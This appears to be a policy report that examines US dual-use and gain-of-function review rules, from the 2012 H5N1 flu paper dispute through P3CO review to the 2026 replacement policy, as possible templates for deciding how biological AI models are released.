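# US review rules for gain-of-function and dual-use research as templates for releasing biological AI models

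## Biological models, release and the US review rules

A biological model is an artificial-intelligence (AI) model trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA, RNA or protein sequences, that predicts or designs biological molecules or genomes. These models are used in medicine and basic research, but some could also help a person make a pathogen more dangerous. A developer who finishes such a model has to decide who may have it. People looking for a rule to guide that decision have often turned to the policies the United States government has used since 2012 to review risky pathogen research. Officials wrote those policies for laboratories and research grants, so it is unclear how much of them applies to software.

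### What a biological model does

Predicting protein structure is the standard example of everyday use. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment is slow. AlphaFold2, a model from DeepMind, predicts it from the order of the amino acids, and a drug researcher can then search the predicted shape for places where a molecule might bind. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) groups AlphaFold2 with tools such as RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins.

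Training produces a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, copy it and change it, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data. The file can be cheap to produce. RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, has 130 million weights, and Moulange and colleagues estimated that training it took eight graphics processors four weeks and cost about $10,000 in 2023. They compared this with a reported $63 million for GPT-4, the strongest language model at the time. Some later biological models took far more computing, but academic laboratories and start-ups can still build useful ones. A regulator who looks only for very large training runs will miss these models.

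A public-health agency would like to predict how the changes in each new variant of a virus found in patients affect its spread, to help decide which variants to watch and whether a vaccine needs updating. Someone with hostile intent might want a model to do the same calculation for a virus that does not yet exist. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, describes a broader concern among biosecurity experts that some biological AI tools could make it easier to engineer dangerous pathogens.

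The extent of that worry is disputed. In 2023 Moulange and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attempt to use such tools for harm, and they expected the first misuse to come from well-resourced groups because making and delivering a biological agent remains hard. Capabilities have since advanced. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research organisation, describes an experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Yet Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, describes information from a model as one small step in a long process. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) she says an attacker must still obtain materials, design, build and test an agent, and then weaponise and release it. The case for restricting a biological model therefore rests on a forecast of what it might add,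 without a record of harm to support it.

Developers can train a chatbot to decline certain requests, but a biological model typically receives a sequence and returns a structure, a score or another sequence, and nothing in that exchange reveals what the user intends. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), such models "represent no notion of intent and cannot refuse a request". Safety therefore depends mostly on external controls, and control over access is one of the main ones.

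### Ways of releasing a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) arranges developers' release options on a spectrum, from models that a company keeps for its own use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download. The table adapts that spectrum to biological models. It also includes publishing a database of predictions, such as the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database of protein shapes, an option that Moulange and colleagues mention and that chatbot developers lack.

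| Option | What an outside user can do | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Nothing | All of it |
| Published predictions | Look up results that the developer has already computed | Choice of which results to publish |
| Hosted access | Send queries to the developer's servers and, on some services, fine-tune the model there | Monitoring, filtering, blocking a user, shutting the service down |
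| Managed access | Whatever the developer grants to users who pass checks: queries or, in some schemes, a download | As for hosted access where users only send queries; after a download, little beyond the terms the recipient accepted |
| Open-weight release | Download, run, copy, fine-tune and pass on the model | Choice of whether to publish later versions |
| Fully open release | All of that, and study or repeat the training with the original data and code | Choice of whether to publish later versions |

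Many people call any downloadable model "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for the last row, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

The biggest change in the table comes when the weights leave the developer's servers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of downloadable models, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues: access is broader, customisation is easier, users can run and adapt the model on their own machines, the developer cannot withdraw access, and the developer cannot monitor or moderate use. The developer of a hosted model can still update a safety filter or cut off a suspicious account.

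Some developers make release less abrupt by opening access in stages and watching how people use the model at each one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes this practice alongside gated and researcher-only access. A developer who begins with hosted access can publish the weights later, but returning to hosting after that would not restore control over them.

Managed access overlaps with the other options because it determines who gets a model but not what they get. NTI defines it as giving only validated users access to the biological models that add to biosecurity risk. Those users might send queries to a server, or they might receive the weights, as in the verified-access programmes that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes, in which developers let only credentialed researchers download them. Sharing the weights carries quite different risks from answering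 queries, because safety then depends on each recipient keeping the file secure and honouring the terms. Terms alone may not be enough, since the same paper reports that people allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

There are good reasons to publish anyway. Open code and data let other scientists reproduce and correct results, and Moulange and colleagues found strong norms of openness among the people who build biological models. RAND's Guerra adds that open weights let an organisation run its own model without relying on a third party. A hospital or university that cannot send its data to an outside company may have no other way to use a model. Each step down the table gives up some control in return for such benefits, and a developer needs a way to judge when the trade is worthwhile.

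### What makes a decision rule workable

A decision rule is a stated test that turns an assessment of risk and benefit into one of a fixed set of actions. "Weigh the benefits against the risks" is probably good advice, but it is not a decision rule, because two careful committees could follow it when reviewing the same model and reach different decisions. One might publish the model's weights and the other withhold them, without either making an identifiable mistake.

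A workable rule passes four tests:

1. Scope: a developer can tell from the rule whether it covers a given model.
2. Evidence: the rule specifies what someone must show about the model, and who must show it.
3. Authority: the rule names the person or body that decides.
4. Consequence: the rule attaches a definite action to each possible finding.

Suppose a university laboratory has built the model of viral spread described above, and its funder has adopted a rule covering any model trained on the sequences of viruses that infect humans. The laboratory must compare its model with publicly available tools on a fixed set of tasks and send the results to a panel at the funder. If the panel finds no improvement over those tools, the laboratory may publish the weights. If the panel finds an improvement, the laboratory may offer only hosted access, and only to users who pass checks. If the laboratory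 submits no results, it may not release the model.

This invented rule passes all four tests but may still be a bad rule. It would cover a good deal of harmless vaccine research and miss a dangerous model trained on animal viruses. The tests measure whether people can apply a rule and check one another's use of it, not whether it covers the right research and models. People can argue properly about that only once the rule's coverage is clear.

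Real rules run into problems on each of the four points. On scope, Moulange and colleagues call it a principal challenge to work out which properties of a biological tool are associated with risk, and they warn against burdening tools that pose little. Evidence may be even harder, since RAND's Guerra concedes that researchers find it very hard to test the whole path from a model to an attack and have to rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. A rule therefore can't depend on proof of real-world danger or safety, so its writers have to choose a measurable proxy and justify that choice.

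Authority is hard to assign because the developers are many, small and spread across countries, so the laboratory that wants to publish a model is often the one that decides whether to release it. The test of consequence matters most in intermediate cases, where a rule offering only "publish" and "withhold" forces a reviewer to one extreme. It also covers what happens when evidence is missing, which is common with a new kind of model. CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has faced a similar problem in planning managed access to its biological AI system, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. It wants clear, objective criteria set in advance for every level of access, so that responsible users anywhere can get the data and tools they need.

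### The US review rules, 2012 to 2026

The US rules developed around gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, and dual use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate life-science research whose products or knowledge someone could misapply, with little or no change, to cause serious harm. Most of these rules are not laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains that agencies write the policies into the terms of grants, so a scientist or university that ignores them risks losing federal money. The service found enforceable legal penalties only in the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold listed pathogens and toxins.

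The dates of the early policies come from the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* page of the federal health department's preparedness office (ASPR) and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Federal DURC policy, for research that the government funds or conducts |
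| 24 September 2014 | Institutional DURC policy, for institutions that receive federal life-science funding |
| 17 October 2014 | Pause in federal funding for certain gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses |
| 9 January 2017 | Government guidance on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), a review before funding |
| 19 December 2017 | Health department's P3CO framework; end of the funding pause |
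| 6 May 2024 | Single policy on DURC and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), with a planned start of 6 May 2025 |
| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292, which directs agencies to revise or replace the 2024 policy |
| 20 July 2026 | Replacement policy, published on 28 July |

The older rules are no longer in force. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and the oversight set out in documents from 2012, 2014 and 2017. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) records that the administration released the policy eight days after its date. Funding agencies were given 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance on carrying it out. P3CO and the other replaced rules remain only as designs, each with its own criteria and procedures.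 Some also have a history of use from which to judge how well they worked.

People return to these rules because they offer the longest American experience of weighing the benefits of biological knowledge against its misuse. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA are decades older but deal with laboratory safety, and the Select Agent Program governs possession of dangerous material, whereas the DURC policies addressed knowledge itself. The 2012 definition, as ASPR gives it, covers "knowledge, information, products, or technologies" that someone could directly misapply. A file of model weights easily fits that description, but the policies then applied only to seven kinds of experiments on 15 agents and toxins.

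The DURC categories are also attractive because they define research by its outcome, such as a change in the range of hosts a pathogen can infect, rather than by the technique used. Moulange and colleagues saw this as a model for defining high-risk activity independently of the technology, so that regulators would not have to rewrite their definitions for each new kind of AI. They listed expanded dual-use review as a possible measure, but noted that scientists and officials already disputed the categories. The idea still appeals to laboratory scientists. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises an article in *Nature* in which Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that DURC policies should reflect the risks arising from AI.

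The government has taken the opposite approach for now. Its 2026 policy exempts purely computational research from its prohibitions unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. Even a policy that covered such research would reach only as far as federal funding does. The Congressional Research Service found that federal policies and guidance generally leave out privately funded research, and in 2024 it listed extending oversight to some of that research as an option for Congress. Most of the rules in the table would not have applied to a company that trained a biological model with its investors' money, whatever the model could do.

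## The H5N1 flu papers and the first dual-use policies

The US government issued its first dual-use policy in March 2012, while officials, scientists and journal editors were arguing over who should be able to read the results in two unpublished papers on bird flu. The experiments were already finished, which makes this dispute the closest parallel in the history of these rules to a decision about releasing a finished AI model.

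H5N1 rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them, but it often kills those it infects. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea 2012), a report for Congress, lists 357 deaths among 604 confirmed human cases by May 2012. NIH had funded two groups to study how the virus might become more transmissible, one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the other by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Each group produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Kawaoka's group sent its manuscript to *Nature*, and Fouchier's group sent its manuscript to *Science*. According to Gottron and Shea, NIH did not know that the results were dual-use until the manuscripts reached the journals.

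### The advice to withhold details, and its reversal

In the autumn of 2011 the government took the question to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. The board could only advise, and the health department had no authority over the journals. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the board members' statement explaining their first recommendation. They agreed unanimously that full publication would probably do more harm than good. They advised the journals to print the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. They called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences".

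The plan would leave out details that scientists who track bird flu in the field might need to recognise a dangerous strain. The editors therefore agreed to consider a shortened version only if those scientists could get the full one, as NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records. In December 2011 the health department announced that the government was working on a secure way to share the full version.

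While officials worked on that, the authors and 37 colleagues paused this kind of research in January for 60 days. They later extended the pause to about a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. The group preferred full publication on public-health grounds and concluded that redacting the papers was not workable.

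The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the standard the members applied. They favoured open communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant near-term risk, or unless the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it.

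The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately aid misuse, because they believed neither described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence from the field had also made it more plausible that the data would help surveillance, and withholding it could damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought the Fouchier manuscript did describe such a virus and would therefore immediately aid misuse. They also doubted that existing surveillance systems could make much use of the data soon.

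Eighteen people with the same manuscript, briefings and standard disagreed about what the manuscript enabled. The board later acknowledged that such assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments". One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, also objected to the evidence they were given. In Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, he complains that nobody from front-line flu surveillance attended and that the classified security briefing was close to useless. A developer who asks a panel whether a biological model is "enabling" should expect similar disagreement unless the panel has first agreed on what to measure.

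### Why vetted access failed

The official findings attribute the reversal to new information, but some members gave another reason. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that officials first led members to expect a system for sharing details with people who needed them, then told them in March that legal and security obstacles ruled it out. The report, WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), describes the remaining choice as publishing everything or nothing. Another member, Ken Berns, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on". According to the board's own draft report, however, officials were still exploring options in March. It is impossible to tell how many votes this changed, but losing the option of restricted sharing plainly made the board more likely to choose full publication.

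The advice itself partly created the legal obstacle. Since 1985, federal policy had been to leave fundamental research open and to classify the rare work that needed secrecy, with no settled arrangement in between. Export-control law made a middle course even harder. It exempts fundamental research, but Gottron and Shea explain that the exemption covers only work that scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. Once the authors agreed to limit distribution, they lost the exemption, and they could need a licence to send the details to a colleague abroad or to show them to a foreign student in the United States, which also counts as an export. Before the March meeting, officials had to obtain special licences from both governments so that foreign experts could read the revised papers, and the experts had to return their paper copies afterwards.

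Even with the legal problem solved, whoever ran the system would have had to store the material, decide who qualified, admit new researchers as they entered the field and punish anyone who passed the details on. The participants in Geneva doubted that the details would stay confidential among so many scattered laboratories. They also thought that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed, since the methods were not new. Some countries might also have stopped sending flu virus samples if Americans controlled who saw the results, because under a 2011 WHO agreement countries share samples and expect to share in the benefits of research on them.

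These obstacles looked worse because nobody had prepared for them. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that John Steinbruner and his collaborators had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need a system for a limited set of vetted users. They say they told the board this, to no effect. Paul Keim, who chaired the board, said working out the distribution was "not our job". Gottron and Shea thought enough federal money might overcome the obstacles, and pointed out that the government already vetted scientists who wanted to handle certain dangerous pathogens.

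The Dutch government used export controls to hold up Fouchier's paper, ruling that he needed a licence before he could send his revised manuscript to *Science*. European rules required such controls for applied research but not for fundamental research. Fouchier argued that his work was fundamental, but applied under protest. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, he might otherwise have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported on 27 April that he had his licence. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

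Erasmus went to court over whether scientists need the state's permission to publish such work. A Dutch court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in mid-2015. According to slides on the Dutch debate from UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the reason was that Erasmus already had its licence and therefore had no case to bring. The appeal left open the question of whether permission is needed.

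Managed access to a biological model would face some of these obstacles and avoid others. In 2012 a vetted reader who learned the withheld details could repeat them to anyone, whereas a user of a hosted model receives only its answers. The developer also, in effect, takes on the job of controlling access, which no agency wanted. If vetted users may download the weights, however, they could pass them to anyone, as readers could with the details in 2012. Deciding who counts as a legitimate user in another country is no easier for a model than for a paper. A university that wants to share weights only with selected researchers abroad would also do well to check whether the restriction would disqualify it from the exemption for openly shared research.

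In its November 2012 draft report the board tried to define which H5N1 results might need restricted communication. It listed four attributes:

- The research produces a strain with properties, such as greater transmissibility, that could cause substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Countermeasures are missing, weak or in short supply.
- Misuse would take little further information and only readily available skills and materials.

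The last three attributes would transfer to an AI model fairly easily, and they are more specific than a general weighing of risk and benefit. But the list is not yet a decision rule, because the board left open whether a study had to show all four attributes, allowed one to outweigh the rest, and attached no particular restriction to any combination.

### The 2012 and 2014 policies

The government issued its DURC policy on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review. The policy revived a broader proposal for dual-use review that the board had made in 2007. Epstein points out that the policy did not deal directly with the H5N1 dispute.

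Under the policy, an agency that funded life-science research had to ask three questions about each project. The first was whether the work involved any of 15 listed agents and toxins, which included highly pathogenic avian influenza, Ebola virus, the bacterium that causes anthrax and both forms of the smallpox virus. The second was whether the project produced, or reviewers could reasonably expect it to produce, one of seven effects.

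- making the consequences of the agent or toxin more harmful
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine's effect without a clinical or agricultural reason
- giving resistance to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helping the agent escape detection
- increasing its stability, its transmissibility or the ability to disseminate it
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a host population more susceptible
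- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent on the list

A project that met both conditions counted as DURC only if the agency judged that it also met the general definition, which depends on how directly someone could misuse the results. Checking the first condition takes little more than a list, the second requires a scientific forecast, and the third requires the kind of judgement that had split the board.

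If the answer was yes, the agency weighed risks and benefits and drew up a risk mitigation plan with the institution or researcher. If a plan could not reduce the risk enough, the agency could ask researchers to redact their publications voluntarily, classify the work, or refuse or end funding. In a footnote, the government conceded that restricting publication might trigger export-control law, which had just prevented redaction of the H5N1 papers. The policy did not resolve that problem.

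The policy's definition of the life sciences included bioinformatics and modelling, so an official could have argued that training a model on Ebola sequences was research involving a listed agent. But the seven effects describe things done to an organism or its hosts, and they are hard to apply to a model's prediction.

The second policy, issued in September 2014, took effect a year later, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences DURC* (2024). It covered the same agents and effects as the first, but required universities and other institutions to identify DURC themselves, through a committee called an institutional review entity, and to ensure that scientists carried out the safeguards. According to ASPR, the reason was that institutions know their own research best. Institutions could also review other work, but federal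 oversight did not cover it.

### What the policies caught and what they missed

Both policies would have covered the H5N1 experiments, but Epstein calls the 2012 policy "both broader and shallower" than the problem the board had faced, because it covered much more than flu but held research that might start a pandemic to the same standard as less dangerous DURC. In 2013, the health department added stricter funding criteria for certain H5N1 research, and these formed the basis of the later P3CO review.

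The best public figures on the first policy come from its first months. NIH found 785 projects that used a listed agent or toxin, 381 at outside institutions and 404 in its own laboratories. It judged ten to be DURC, all at outside institutions. Seven involved influenza, and the others involved the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and botulism. Later figures are sparse, but slides from NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, show that projects involving DURC received less than 0.3% of its $4.4 billion budget in 2015, or under about $13 million.

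So the policies singled out very little research, which answers the fear that they would hold back microbiology. But neither figure shows what the reviewers missed, so the figures can't show whether the policies singled out the right research. Gottron and Shea warned that officials who spend most of their time clearing harmless projects may come to expect every project to be harmless. They also pointed out that a short list would leave out research on a pathogen's unlisted relatives, such as a 2001 mousepox study that had raised fears about smallpox vaccination. The 2012 policy also covered only federally funded research, and the federal government paid for only about 53% of basic research and 42% of applied research in the United States in 2009.

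In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published an article by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans, who had made horsepox virus, another relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Evans worked at the University of Alberta in Canada, and Tonix, an American drug company interested in a new smallpox vaccine, funded the project. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox. The US policies did not apply, since the money was private and horsepox was not among the 15 agents. The journal's own dual-use committee examined the manuscript and decided that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks.

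That committee was the last reviewer that could have stopped the paper, but it had little power. The virus already existed, and the company had announced it the year before. If the committee had said no, the authors could have tried another journal. Gottron and Shea had pointed out in 2012 that journals compete across borders and that one may legally print what another has refused. They also doubted that journals could hold back contentious results once scientists had other ways to circulate them. A model's developer can already upload the weights without an editor's approval.

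### Reviewing early or late

The board concluded from the events of 2012 that dual-use questions need attention early in a project, before a manuscript is ready for print. By the time it gave its first advice, Fouchier's study had been public in outline for months. The researchers had done what NIH paid them to do, had followed its safety guidelines, and wanted the credit for publishing their work. A reviewer who objects at that stage cannot undo the work and is asking researchers to give up the credit for it.

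A biological model reaches the same point when training ends. The developer has spent the money, may have promised the weights to collaborators or a funder, and usually has a paper to publish with them. A rival may be about to release something similar. Any panel that meets at this stage will feel pressure to approve the release, and the easiest justification is that refusal would achieve little.

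The argument for late review is that reviewers can see what the project has produced. An early reviewer has to predict the results, and some of the most worrying ones are unexpected. In 2014 Scientists for Science, a group of researchers that included Kawaoka and Fouchier, argued that unforeseen results make it hard to assess risks and benefits accurately. The H5N1 case partly supports this argument. The majority's view depended on how the modified viruses behaved in ferrets, which nobody knew when NIH approved the grants. Models are, if anything, harder to judge in advance, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A reviewer who sees only the training plan can question the purpose or the choice of data, but would have to guess at the model's abilities.

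The 2012 policy dealt with this by having agencies review progress reports as well as proposals. A model developer could also split its review into two stages. Before training, the developer and a reviewer would agree on which tests the finished model must undergo and what form of access would follow from each result. They would run the tests after training, before anyone outside received the weights. The developer would therefore have agreed to the consequences of the results before there was anything to publish.

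## P3CO review: criteria, process and record

The P3CO framework moved the decision to before the government funded the research, the earliest practical point. It came out of the 2014 funding pause, which affected 21 NIH projects according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies. During the pause, NSABB advised that a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need an extra review. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) turned that advice into guidance for federal departments, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then adopted its own version. P3CO resembles a model release decision more closely than the DURC policies do, because a panel assesses a single project against a fixed list of criteria and recommends yes, no or yes with conditions.

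### What triggers a review

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) sets the scope of review with two definitions. A potential pandemic pathogen is likely to be highly transmissible and to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, and is also likely to be highly virulent and to cause significant illness or death. An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen is one that results from an increase in a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. A project needs department-level review if the funding agency reasonably anticipates that the work will create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen.

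HHS excluded pathogens found in nature, however dangerous. It also excluded surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing samples, and vaccine development and production, which can involve making strains that grow faster.

Unlike the DURC policies, P3CO had no list of organisms, so officials could send a project for review even if it used a virus that nobody had thought to list. But they had to make a harder forecast, predicting what an experiment would produce and then judging how the product would behave in a human population, which no laboratory can test directly.

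### From referral to funding

Peer reviewers first judge whether a proposal has scientific merit. The funding agency then decides whether it falls within the P3CO definition. Every referral up to September 2022 came from NIAID, where a programme officer flags possible cases and a committee decides which to refer. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), the committee also sets out the applicant's options, which include going to the department's panel, changing or removing the work that needs review, and submitting a new proposal.

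ASPR coordinates the panel. HHS wanted the panel's members to have expertise in scientific research, biosafety, biosecurity, medical countermeasures, law, ethics, public health and biodefence, among other fields. They examine a risk-benefit analysis and a risk mitigation plan, and take extra care with projects likely to have any of seven effects, which closely follow those in the 2012 DURC policy. They can find the research acceptable for funding, unacceptable, or acceptable if the researchers modify certain experiments or the agency or institution adds safeguards.

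The funding agency makes the final decision, and the panel's advice does not bind it. HHS officials told GAO that, while the White House guidance was being written, the National Security Council determined that only the funding agency could award money and attach conditions. If the agency funds the research, it writes the safeguards into the terms of the grant, checks that the researchers follow them, and reports its decision to HHS and OSTP.

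The agency that wants to fund the research decides whether to refer a proposal to the review panel and can overrule the panel's recommendations. The power to refer has probably mattered more in practice. GAO found that the grant terms of the two projects NIAID funded after review matched the panel's recommendations, but the panel cannot review a proposal that an agency has not referred.

### The eight criteria

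In plain words, the panel has to find that:

1. Independent experts have judged the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No other feasible method would answer the same question equally well with less risk.
5. The researcher and the institution have shown that they can and will work safely and securely, and that they can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
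6. The researchers will communicate their results responsibly, within the law and the terms of their funding, so that the research can deliver its benefits.
7. The type of funding allows the government and the institution to manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable, taking into account values such as avoiding harm, doing good, justice, respect for persons, scientific freedom and responsible stewardship.

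The 2024 policy appears to have kept seven of these criteria and dropped the second. If so, the change made little difference, because a project reached the panel only if the agency already expected it to involve a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

The panel recommends against funding a project that fails any of the eight criteria, so an important scientific question cannot make up for a careless laboratory. This makes P3CO much closer to a decision rule than NSABB's 2012 list of attributes, which allowed one attribute to outweigh the others. P3CO also specifies who decides and allows outcomes between approval and refusal.

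The weakness of P3CO review is the evidence it requires. Some of the criteria direct the panel to something it can check. HHS officials told GAO that for the fifth, the panel looks at an institution's past record of following safety and security procedures. The fourth requires the panel to compare methods, which experts in the field can debate with some precision. The third requires the panel to weigh benefits against risks but gives it no rule for deciding. HHS supplied no scale for measuring risk or benefit, no threshold that a project must reach, and no weights for comparing a possible vaccine with a small chance of a pandemic.

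### Why the numbers did not settle it

The government had already paid for a study meant to supply the missing numbers. To inform NSABB, NIH commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research on influenza viruses and coronaviruses. Rocco Casagrande led the eight-month study and describes its three parts in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016): a quantitative assessment of accident risks, a "semi-quantitative" assessment of security risks such as deliberate misuse, and an assessment of benefits. The study compared research on modified and natural pathogens to find how much the modification changed the risk.

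Because of gaps in the data on laboratory safety, the team could give only relative figures, not absolute ones. Relative figures can rank experiments, but they cannot show whether any of them is safe enough. Suppose work on a modified strain is ten times as likely to start a pandemic as work on the natural strain. If the yearly risk from the natural strain is one in a million, the risk from the modified strain is one in 100,000, which a panel might accept. If the risk from the natural strain is one in a thousand, the risk from the modified strain is one in a hundred, which a panel would surely refuse.

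The result also depends on the pathogen chosen for comparison. A modified virus looks much less alarming compared with the 1918 pandemic influenza strain than with a mild seasonal one. In February 2016 Casagrande put the use of the 1918 strain as a comparator on the agenda for a National Academies meeting.

Outsiders had little time to check Gryphon Scientific's report. Klotz (2015) notes in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* that he had less than a month to comment on its roughly one thousand pages, so he kept to the chapter on accidents. NSABB (2016) recorded that NIH also commissioned a separate ethical analysis, which suggests that officials did not expect to decide the matter on the figures alone.

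Better accident data would not have settled the dispute over benefits. For its 2026 report, GAO reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts. Seven agreed that this research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one called the advances incremental. They split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. GAO chose some of the experts to represent opposing views, so the even split is weak evidence of opinion in the field. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a benefit. Some authors in the literature count a study as beneficial if it adds to knowledge that vaccine developers later use. Others count only direct use in developing a product, and by that measure they find almost no benefit. HHS wrote "potential benefits to society" into the third criterion without choosing between these views.

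The research has no agreed record of harm either. GAO found broad agreement that it can be dangerous, but none of the literature GAO reviewed identified an accident or outbreak that the research had definitely caused. One of the eight experts was convinced that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, while the other seven identified no definite case. The panel therefore had to compare a disputed benefit with a harm that people could only estimate.

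### What the panel reviewed

The panel had reviewed three projects, all involving influenza, by September 2022 and a fourth by July 2025. The details in the table come from an account HHS published and from GAO's two reports.

| Project | Referred | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two projects on highly pathogenic avian influenza, first funded in 2013 | 2018 | The panel found both acceptable with changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks. NIAID released the money in 2019 with those changes as grant terms. Both projects have ended. |
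| A third influenza project | 2019 | The panel found part of the work acceptable with extra safeguards. NIAID moved all the money to approaches that did not involve enhanced pathogens. |
| A fourth project | Between September 2022 and July 2025 | The project received no funding. |

NIH had funded the projects in the first two cases before the 2014 pause and had then redirected their money to other research, so the panel was deciding whether to restart the projects. It found that no equally effective and less risky method was available for either.

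The third case is harder to reconcile with the criteria. Under HHS's rule, the panel could accept part of the project only if no safer method would answer the same question equally well. NIAID then funded safer methods instead. Perhaps those methods answered a slightly different question, or answered the same one less well, and NIAID accepted that loss. The agency was more cautious than the panel, although critics of the process might expect a funder of the research to be less cautious.

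P3CO stayed in use longer than planned because the president ordered a revision of the 2024 policy meant to replace it just before that policy was due to start. Kuiken (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reported in July that the older policies still governed the research. By then, NIH had suspended funding for projects it considered dangerous gain-of-function research.

### Work that never reached the panel

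Four reviews in more than seven years would be worrying if agencies had failed to refer other projects that met the definition. GAO concluded in 2023 that HHS could not be sure whether they had, because it had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" means. One expert told GAO that some people might read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". Officials at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) agreed that it was open to subjective interpretation. NIH officials said the referral criteria were well defined and adequate. But NIAID had written its own guidance on when to refer a proposal, in which it told staff to err on the side of inclusion, and GAO took this guidance as a sign that staff needed more clarity.

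The best-known dispute concerns an NIH grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a research non-profit, to study the risk of SARS-related bat coronaviruses spreading to people. NIH gave GAO two reasons for not referring the grant for P3CO review. The viruses had not been shown to infect humans, so NIH did not consider them potential pandemic pathogens, and it did not anticipate that the experiments would make them more virulent or transmissible in humans.

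The first reason concerns the viruses the researchers started with, but HHS's definition concerns the pathogen that results from the work, and a virus that doesn't meet the definition at the start can meet it by the end. The first reason also relies on a lack of evidence of human infection, which is usual for a virus newly found in bats. Earlier studies had given some warning by showing that some horseshoe bat coronaviruses could infect human cells in the laboratory, though this falls well short of showing that they could spread among people.

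NIH's second reason is stronger because it addresses the framework's criterion, but later events complicate it. After the project's second year, the researchers reported that they had built hybrid viruses resembling SARS. NIH staff flagged this as a risk and added a grant condition that work on such hybrids had to stop if they grew more than a set amount beyond a comparison virus. A defender can call this sensible caution about an unlikely result, while a critic can reply that officials who write a stopping rule for a result have anticipated it. The framework can't settle this dispute because HHS never specified how likely a result had to be before an agency should refer a project.

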